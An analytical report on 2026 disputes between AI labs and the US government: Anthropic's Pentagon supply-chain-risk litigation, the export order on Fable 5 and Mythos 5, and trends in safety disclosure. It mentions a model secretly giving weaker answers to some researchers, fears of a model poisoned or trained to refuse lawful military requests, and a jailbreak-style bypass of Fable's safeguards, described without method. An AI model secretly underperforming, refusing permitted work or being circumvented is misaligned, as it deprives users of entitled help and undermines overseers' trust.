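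The two rulings on the definition of risk can therefore both be right. Steptoe reports that the D.C. Circuit did not dispute that § 3252 requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had none. Its majority also deferred more to the Pentagon. It asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and said courts should resolve ambiguities in the law in the government's favour when national security is at stake.

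According to Steptoe, the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that § 4713 also required malicious intent and that Hegseth had therefore used it unlawfully. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, states instead that she thought Anthropic did fall within the law's definition of a supply chain risk. This is probably a mistake, because that view would have been a reason to join the majority. Steptoe's version also fits her comments at the hearing in May, when she described the Pentagon's actions as "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

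The courts also disagreed about procedure. Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by publicly barring it from federal work before giving it a chance to respond. She thought a response would have mattered because Anthropic could easily have shown that it could not switch Claude off. She cited a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that the government should have given notice to Hesai, which it had labelled a "Chinese military company".

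The D.C. Circuit majority nevertheless rejected Anthropic's complaint. It accepted that the Pentagon had skipped steps § 4713 requires before an exclusion, but considered the error harmless, Mondaq reports. It thought the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards. This reasoning is more convincing for the majority's theory of the case than for Michael's, because a hearing could have disproved his claim about backdoors but would not have changed the fact that Anthropic refused the contract clause.

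### Speech or contract

Both courts looked at the same events when they ruled on free speech, and both had to decide whether the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic criticised it or because Anthropic refused its terms. Different definitions of risk therefore don't explain why they disagreed on this issue.

Under the test Lin used, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. If Anthropic succeeded, the government had to prove that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not just that it could have.

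Lin decided every part in Anthropic's favour. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written in his memo that its behaviour in the press increased the risk. She also relied on the timing. Nobody in the government's file had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the newspapers, and the penalties came the day after Amodei's public statement. She thought Michael's friendly email of 4 March showed that the private negotiations had been going well while Hegseth made a public example of the company.

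The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted a similar argument. Steptoe reports that the majority agreed Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered a penalty, but found no connection between the speech and the penalty. In the majority's view, the Pentagon removed Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential to national security.

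There is evidence for both readings. Trump's complaint that Anthropic wanted the military to obey its terms of service was plainly about the contract. Michael's email also fits the majority's view, because if the contract was the problem, a deal would have solved it. Lin's point that the Pentagon had tolerated the restrictions for two years is not decisive, since a customer may accept a limit while trying out a product and reject it once it wants to use the product everywhere.

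But a contract dispute doesn't explain the scale of the response. A buyer that dislikes a seller's terms can buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Trump instead barred Anthropic from agencies with no military role, and Hegseth tried to stop defence contractors from dealing with it at all. The government later conceded that it had no legal basis for Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. The most plausible reading is that the Pentagon dropped Anthropic for refusing its terms, and that officials went further because the company had criticised them in public.

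That could also explain why the two courts reached different conclusions from the same events. Lin reviewed Trump's order and Hegseth's post as well as the § 3252 designation, and those first two contain most of the angry language. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) in the D.C. Circuit concerned only the Pentagon's notice under § 4713.

Nobody can say how much of the punishment Anthropic would have avoided by keeping quiet, because there is no comparable company that refused the Pentagon's terms without saying so publicly, or that accepted them while criticising the Pentagon in the press.

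Lin described the designation as punishment for a public opinion, while the D.C. Circuit described it as a response to a usage restriction. Neither court treated it as a penalty for publishing test results. However, Amodei came close to such a disclosure in his statement of 26 February, when he publicly admitted that his company's product had a weakness. He said that today's technology could not handle some uses "safely and reliably".

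Hegseth does not seem to have minded that admission. He had called Anthropic's concerns understandable three days before his post, and the post attacked the company's ideology and its wish to limit the military. Still, another supplier might conclude that publicly telling the Pentagon what a product can't do is risky. It could sign the contract and leave the military to discover the weakness, which would be worse for the soldiers who rely on the product.

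### The Pentagon's best argument

The Pentagon's best argument is that an army cannot depend on a supplier that can withhold or alter a tool needed in battle. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defended this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

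The simplest version of this argument, that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, failed in court. Michael had made it in the memo and in a statement of 17 March, but Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it could not access a model on the Pentagon's systems and that such a model does not change on its own. By 24 March, Michael was writing only about the risk in future versions of Claude. The government later argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" one to make it follow the company's moral views.

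The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of the government's argument that doesn't require a secret plot. According to Steptoe, the court relied on Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to worry that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a real operation.

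Testing may not remove the worry that a model will wrongly refuse military requests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Pentagon gives a model 3,000 realistic requests and it wrongly refuses none. A common rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of tests to get the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence, which here is 1 in 1,000. If the armed forces then make 100,000 requests a day, the model could still wrongly refuse up to 100 of them.

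The calculation is the same for any company's model, so it alone can't justify excluding only Anthropic. The Pentagon must also argue that a company with moral objections to certain uses has a reason to train its model to refuse them. Failures would then concentrate in the operations the company objects to, and an average over routine requests could hide them.

Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model on its intended tasks before using it, and decides when to install a new version. The Pentagon offered no evidence that its tests were too weak to catch tampering, and the government cited no evidence of wrongdoing from an audit of Anthropic's existing technology. Lin also noted that the Pentagon could have removed Claude from its systems through ordinary purchasing rules. The government objected that these rules would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor, but Michael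 had not mentioned that problem in his memo, and Lin thought ordinary rules could deal with it.

The economics of disclosure points to another problem with the Pentagon's reasoning. Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly which uses it objected to. A supplier with the same objections could have said nothing, won the contract and trained its model to refuse those uses. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, buyers are most suspicious of silent suppliers, but Hegseth treated silence as a point in their favour. A supplier that signs an "all lawful uses" clause does give the Pentagon a promise to enforce, but that promise is little help if the model refuses in the middle of a battle.

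Lin also thought the government had not acted as if it really feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security, and by April the White House was discussing cooperation on the company's new Mythos model. According to news reports, the National Security Agency had begun using it.

The government has a reasonable answer to part of this. A product can be essential even if its supplier is unreliable, which would be a reason to compel the supplier to cooperate. An agency can also use a powerful hacking model to find software flaws without trusting it in combat. Michael's email is harder to explain, because it suggests he would soon have signed a contract with a company he had just called an "unacceptable national security threat".

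### Who supported each side

Friend-of-the-court briefs let people outside a case offer arguments to the judges. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists 15 such briefs for Anthropic in the main round of argument before the D.C. Circuit, and one for the government, from Thayer. Anthropic's supporters included former heads of the military services, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and a group of Catholic theologians. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities.

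The fifteen-to-one split in briefs is useful mainly as evidence of how the technology industry saw the threat, since the result showed that it was a poor guide to the law. TechNet and three other trade associations joined the case even though some of their members might have gained from Anthropic's exclusion. In California, trade groups told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any prior "findings or process".

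After Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit, former CIA director Leon Panetta and others asked the full court to rehear the case. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports the claim that the company's position strengthens the government's global edge in AI. On this view, limits on a model's use are an advantage for the country, which is a direct reply to the Pentagon.

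The ruling could also discourage other suppliers from adding safeguards. If a supplier's reasons do not matter, a company that makes its model refuse some requests for good safety reasons is in the same legal position as one that does so to obstruct the military. The easiest way to avoid trouble would be to remove the safeguard. A more sensible response would be to build a separate version for the military and agree with the Pentagon on what it should refuse, but Claude Gov was already an attempt to do this, and it did not prevent the dispute.

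### What Anthropic stood to lose

The lost contract was a small part of the cost of the exclusion. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, an average of at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of the $65 billion revenue run rate that Reuters reported for July 2026.

Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings could have done much more damage, because so many companies sell to the Pentagon. Anthropic told Lin that, if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It expected to lose "multiple billions of dollars" in revenue in 2026. A loss of $3 billion, for example, would equal 30% of its 2025 revenue, but less than 5% of the run rate it had reached by July 2026.

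These are the company's own estimates, but Lin noted in the order that the government offered no evidence against them. Lin also noted that more than 100 business customers had already contacted Anthropic to express fear or doubt about working with it, and that one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

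The D.C. Circuit gave the financial harm less weight in April and refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

The government argued that Anthropic's growth in the spring showed the company had suffered little. Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked the measures she was reviewing on 26 March, less than a month after Trump's order. Anthropic's later revenue can't show what would have happened if the measures had stayed in force. It also can't show whether customers disliked the company's position, since many of those who called were worried about losing their own government work. The reported rise in downloads of the Claude app may mean that some members of the public rewarded the company for its position.

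None of this harm came from publishing safety research, but it affects what a company might expect to lose by speaking publicly. Before 2026, an executive considering a public statement about the dangers of AI in war might have expected some bad press, but now has to consider a possible government-wide ban as well.

### Evidence that people will speak less

The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the measures would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology and how others might misuse it catastrophically. This matters for safety research because the same people find and report failure modes.

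At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether officials would violate the First Amendment if they ended a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The lawyer was reluctant to give a yes or no answer. That exchange would give a contractor good reason to be careful about what it published.

Even so, this is mostly evidence of what people feared. Lin's order does not identify a paper that a researcher withheld or a test that a lab cancelled because of the designation. That is partly because such decisions leave little evidence, and partly because Anthropic did not legally need an example, only to show that the measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking.

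Anthropic itself kept speaking publicly. The government told Lin that the company "continues to speak freely", and she answered that her injunction had restored its position. But after the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic in September, the company still reported its models' faults, and Amodei published another essay calling for regulation in November. A start-up that depended on a single defence contract could not take the same risk.

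Companies may also learn from the dispute to separate their research from their opinions. A lab wanting to stay on good terms with the Pentagon could keep publishing tests of deception and blackmail, none of which Michael cited, while refusing to comment on autonomous weapons. This would protect the system cards but remove some of the best-informed people from a public debate about war. Separating the two would be harder when the research concerns a military use. A lab that found its model often misidentified targets could hardly publish the result without suggesting that the military should not use the model for targeting.

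### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Vanguard USA reports that Anthropic also claimed the Pentagon had skipped the notice Congress required, the ruling conflicted with the circuit's own due process decisions, and the majority had ignored clear evidence of retaliation for speech about AI safety.

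The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to accept if the majority's reading applies to every supplier whose product might not do what the Pentagon wants.

Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but the odds that it would take this case also depend on how many similar rulings it let stand.

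For now, Lin's injunction blocks the § 3252 designation, Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own contracts under § 4713. Mondaq advises contractors that they have no duty to remove Anthropic's products unless a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. Steptoe reported that, as of 19 October, the Pentagon had still not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

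## The June 2026 export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three months after the Pentagon objected to the terms on which Anthropic sold Claude, the Commerce Department barred foreigners everywhere from using the company's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all its customers. The company had spent two months telling the public how dangerous such models could be, so this looks like the most likely case of a government punishing a lab for its own warnings.

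### What Anthropic had said

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not put it on general sale. The company claimed that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Anthropic set up Project Glasswing so that partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase could use the model to repair important software before attackers had similar tools (Anthropic, 2026).

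On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, which anyone could buy, was the same model with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that models of this class pose "a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors", meaning that the models could give attackers help they could not get elsewhere.

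Anthropic went further in the system card, whose hidden limits on AI research angered scientists that week. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", referring to chemical and biological weapons, not hacking. It described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had evaluated for hacking, but only modestly better than Mythos Preview, which officials had known about since April.

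### The order and its reversal

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they urged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

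The government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. The directive also barred the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Amodei called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick after realising that the order effectively meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

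Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The official told Axios that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, had found earlier changes inadequate. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, in a letter citing "significant progress" in the talks. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

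In return, Anthropic promised the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, computing power for tests, and prompt notice of significant bypasses. It also agreed to show officials its reports on misuse before publishing them. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments. Officials cannot veto a report under the agreement, but the risk of renewed controls gives the company a strong reason to listen if an official dislikes a draft.

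The direct loss of sales was probably small for a company of Anthropic's size, because its other models stayed on sale and Fable 5 had been out for only three days. At the July run rate of $65 billion, Anthropic's total revenue was about $178 million a day, or $3.4 billion over the 19 days the models were unavailable.

The damage to Anthropic's reputation for reliability is harder to estimate. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, and that French politicians urged Europeans to back their own AI firms. Foreign customers could not avoid the risk by moving to OpenAI, because the US government could cut off OpenAI's models too, so some of the damage fell on other American AI companies.

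### How export rules reach foreigners inside the country

If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign citizen in California, US law can treat this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The rule exists because an engineer can take knowledge home as easily as parts. It generally does not apply to permanent residents.

The Commerce Department issued the order through an "is informed" letter, which requires a particular company to get a licence for certain exports. The letter cited both a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the military intelligence rule names specific countries, including China and Russia, whereas the order covered foreigners from every country.

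It was also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software does not count if the user never receives the underlying technology. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer but not the numerical weights that make up the model. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

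Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the government might respond by pointing to distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can reveal the knowledge in a model, access starts to look like a transfer of technology. In court, the government could cite Anthropic's own frequent warnings that Chinese labs distil its models. The article considers the argument weak, because the rules exempt software in machine-readable form even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

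### Why the government acted

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about the danger and about what happened on 12 June. This table summarises their accounts, mainly from Anthropic's statements, Axios and Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

| Question | Officials' account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| How much warning did the company get? | Officials spent hours asking it to cooperate | The government gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat |
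| How did Amodei respond? | He refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model | He argued that the bypass was narrow and did not show a flaw in the safety systems |
| How serious was the bypass? | It opened up dangerous hacking abilities | It gave no help that was specific to Mythos |
| Why act against only one company? | No other model on the market had reached Mythos's level | Other public models could produce the same results |

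#### The Amazon report

The timing supports the view that officials were reacting to the Amazon report. Anthropic had told the government several times that Fable 5 would come out on 9 June, and a source close to the company said the government did not object. The order came the day after Jassy's call. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Both accounts can be true if the call prompted the evaluation, but officials would then have had about a day to carry it out.

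The finding was apparently modest, which weakens this explanation. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most serious demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line". Other security experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same problem.

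Officials had a reasonable answer, because a bypass of a weaker model exposes only that model's abilities, whereas a bypass of Fable might lead to one that exposed everything Mythos could do. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that the Amazon finding convinced officials that such bypasses were close.

They also had some independent evidence for this fear. On launch day, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute wrote publicly that his team had defeated some of Fable's safeguards within hours and had made "substantial progress" towards a general method. At the end of June, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found such a method. The disagreement was therefore mainly about how strongly a small breach indicates that a large one is likely, and testing other companies' models could not settle that.

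#### Hostility to the company

Fear of a larger breach does not explain why the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes or why it barred citizens of allied countries. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. He and Christopher Padilla, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, noted that the government was allowing sales of advanced AI chips to China. If it considered Chinese access to powerful AI intolerable, it would presumably have been stricter about the chips.

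David Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute and said the administration had issued it reluctantly. Some officials also distrusted Anthropic for a more specific reason than its politics. Citing *The Washington Post*, Herrera and Nolan report that the government approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. According to the *Post*, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable launched, which was also before Amazon had found anything.

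The treatment of OpenAI also makes hostility unlikely to be the whole explanation. That same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). OpenAI agreed, but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Anthropic, by contrast, got an order backed by criminal penalties. The difference might reflect favouritism, but GPT-5.6 was not yet on general sale, so the government did not need to force anyone to withdraw it.

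The controls were also lifted after 18 days, which would have been odd if the aim had been to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon, by contrast, kept its own designation in place.

#### Anthropic's own account of the danger

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes critics who thought Anthropic had brought the export order on itself. One of them, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, blamed the company's publicity. He wrote that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release," a government eventually believes you.

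Anthropic's warnings may well have made the order easier to justify, because an official can more easily call a product a security threat when its maker has already done so. But the warnings had been public for 66 days when the department acted, and in that time the government helped test Fable's safeguards and reportedly raised no objection to its release. If the warnings had been enough to bring an order, it would probably have come in April, or when Anthropic announced that it planned to sell a version to the public.

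Officials could also learn about the model's abilities without reading Anthropic's posts. Security agencies had worked with the company on the release of Mythos, and dozens of businesses were using the model to find flaws. Even if Anthropic had described it as a modest improvement, the agencies would have discovered its abilities, and Amazon could have found the bypass.

The most plausible explanation combines all three. The model's actual capabilities alarmed the security agencies, Amazon's report gave them a reason to act immediately, and months of bad relations made officials less patient with a company that told them they were mistaken. Anthropic's warnings probably contributed least, since the first two factors would have been the same if Anthropic had said nothing. If so, little of the harm was a penalty for disclosure.

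Anthropic might have done better by disclosing more. Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass before Jassy told the White House, so Anthropic had at least a short time to inform officials itself, perhaps with a plan to fix it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously and moved to fix it or pause access. That is easy to say in hindsight, but the source's complaint was that Anthropic had been complacent, not that it had been too frank.

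Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, drew the opposite lesson, warning that the order could make labs less open with the government. Even if a lab told officials less about new models, it could not stop an investor or customer from calling the White House, as Amazon did.

#### What is still secret

Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter on 16 June, but the letter does not identify the military intelligence uses that the models made possible. Officials say they ran their own tests, but no results seem to be public. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns, and Amazon would not discuss its conversations with the government. It is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable on its own initiative or because officials had asked for its opinion.

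Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. If true, this would make the rush much easier to understand. But Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI made a more formal admission of danger on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. Astra was the company's first model at that level. OpenAI had said on 7 August that it could not rule out the rating, and Reuters reported that it also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September.

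OpenAI limited access much as Anthropic had. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full hacking abilities, while the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. But OpenAI's warning was arguably clearer, because it declared that its model had crossed a danger threshold the company itself had written, whereas Anthropic had described what its model could do.

The US government does not seem to have responded with an export order. Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI that month was about the Hugging Face attack. A blunt declaration that a model is dangerous therefore does not always lead the government to shut it down, even when the model goes on sale within days.

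The comparison can't show that officials would have treated Anthropic the same way in September. OpenAI had better relations with the White House, and Sam Altman had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit a few days after the order against Anthropic. No company is known to have called the treasury secretary about a bypass in Astra. The government also had more experience by then. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary scheme in which developers could show officials a model up to 30 days before release, and OpenAI had already accepted limits on GPT-5.6. Officials may have asked for changes to Astra in private, which would mean the government controlled the release without issuing an order.

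Anthropic later released more models of the same class. By October it was offering Mythos 5.1 to security professionals who passed its checks, and in November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. No new export order seems to have followed, although Trump had spent part of September calling warnings about AI a hoax. This suggests that officials cared more about Anthropic's promises in June than about how it described its models or how much they liked the company.

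Two cases are too few to measure how much a warning raises the risk of an order. Suppose a lab that declares its model dangerous has either a 10% or a 40% chance of receiving an order. Exactly one order in two independent cases would happen 18% of the time if the chance were 10%, and 48% of the time if it were 40%. The result is less than three times as likely at 40% as at 10%, which is weak evidence given how many other ways the two companies differed.

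The most useful comparison would be with a lab that built a model as capable as Mythos and told nobody. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward under a scheme that was supposed to be voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That threat gives a lab good reason to tell officials about a dangerous model before selling it, but much less reason to tell the public.

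## How rival labs and lawmakers have responded

If it had become dangerous for labs to publish their failures, those that watched Anthropic's troubles in 2026 should have begun to publish less, or later. Lawmakers would also have had more reason to intervene, because a disclosure rule that applies to every lab removes the advantage of staying silent. There is evidence on both points, although the most careful study of what labs publish ended before the worst of those troubles began.

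### Transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 questions about what they disclose, from their training data to how people use their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, close to the first edition's 37 in 2023. Exame still treated this edition as the latest in October 2026 (*Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, 2026).

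Aigazine lists the 2025 scores for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which are consistent with the averages in the paper. The table's last column gives each company's result on five questions about risk, such as whether it tested the model for risks before release and which outsiders took part.

| Company | Score in 2024 | Score in 2025 | Risk questions satisfied in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | 100% |
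| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 60% |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 20% |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | 40% |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 60% |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 20% |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | 0% |
| xAI | – | 14 | 0% |

The fall in the average exaggerates the change, because the two editions scored different companies. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell only from about 55 to 49. IBM and Writer improved a great deal, while the other seven lost points, with Meta and Mistral accounting for about two-thirds of that loss. The questions also got harder. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and kept only 9 unchanged, so a company could lose points without withholding anything it used to publish. A few companies did withdraw information, including AI21 Labs, which in 2024 disclosed how much computing power it used for training but in 2025 did not.

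Companies seem to guard how they build models more closely than what they know about the risks. OpenAI lost 14 points overall but tied with Anthropic on the risk questions. Neither company satisfied more than 3 of the 34 questions about data, computing power and other ingredients of a model. Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies may see their computing power as a competitive advantage. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such lawsuit, so it has a reason unrelated to the White House to be careful about what it says about its data.

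The index can't show how labs reacted to Anthropic's political troubles. The researchers and companies prepared their reports in May and June 2025, months before David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering and well before the Pentagon excluded it. The next edition should be more informative if it keeps the same questions.

Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted submitted a report on themselves, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Anthropic was one of those that stopped, so the researchers compiled its report from public documents. Of the companies that declined, one said it was not really an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency did not suit a company selling to businesses, and a third that its team was too busy. None of these reasons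 is political, though a company afraid of the government might not say so to academics.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it, because industry-wide pressures can't explain scores from 14 to 95. But companies also face different pressures. IBM sells mainly to businesses and does not build the most capable models, so it has little to disclose that would alarm anyone. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one, which would make sense if their audience only cares whether they meet a minimum standard.

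WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, gave no company more than a C+ in its July 2026 index, which covers the months of the Pentagon dispute. The institute's evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier safety commitments. But companies can weaken their commitments without publishing fewer findings. Two months after the index, OpenAI declared that one of its models had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a lab trying to avoid attention would be very unlikely to do.

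The best measure would be a yearly count of papers in which labs report faults in their own models. Strauss and colleagues' count of safety papers ends in March 2025, and nobody seems to have extended it through 2026.

### Late and missing system cards

The worst gaps in documentation came in 2025, before the government had punished anyone. British lawmakers scrutinized Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4, but it did publish a shorter model card that covered matters such as training emissions.

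xAI went further. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, despite Elon Musk's long record of warning about AI, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. xAI published a safety policy in August and promptly got into trouble over it. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reports that the watchdog AI Lab Watch found that the company's next release, Grok Code Fast 1, violated the policy. The evidence came from xAI's own documents. A company with no policy and no documents could not have been caught this way, so the episode is a small example of publication making a company look worse than silence had.

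Even so, xAI kept publishing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April, covers malicious use and loss of control, and assesses the model's abilities in weapons, hacking and manipulation. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June. Park (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* that the company, now part of SpaceX, launched Grok 4.5 in July without a system card. This claim needs confirmation from a better source, because the site's reporters, which it calls "minds", appear to be AI systems.

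SpaceXAI published a card for Grok 4.6 in August and used it to win customers. In the card, the company promises to "never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models" and lists AI research among the uses it wants to preserve. Two months earlier, Anthropic had admitted in a system card that Fable 5 would secretly give weaker answers to some AI researchers. SpaceXAI's promise does not name Anthropic, but a reader who remembered the row would understand the contrast. This is one of the clearer cases of a rival exploiting something Anthropic disclosed, though the disclosure concerned a policy towards customers rather than a failure mode.

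Gaps in documentation are also getting easier to spot. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns the labs' model cards into a set of trading cards, including ones for Meta's recent Muse models and for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so that readers can compare the safety evidence and see what is missing. Economic theory suggests that withholding a result protects a lab less once outsiders expect to see it, and readers who notice a gap in the cards will expect a result.

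### Other reasons to withhold

A lab that publishes less may be protecting a trade secret, keeping a dangerous method from attackers, or saving staff time. Charnock and colleagues discuss these reasons as they apply to models that labs use internally, and suggest compromises that would let labs still publish something. These compromises are a rough way to tell the motives apart, because a lab with an innocent reason for secrecy should be willing to accept the compromise that addresses it.

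| Reason to withhold | Example | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | How much computing power goes to internal research | Publish a rough summary, or publish after a short delay |
| Misuse | How the lab's safeguards work | Show the details to trusted testers |
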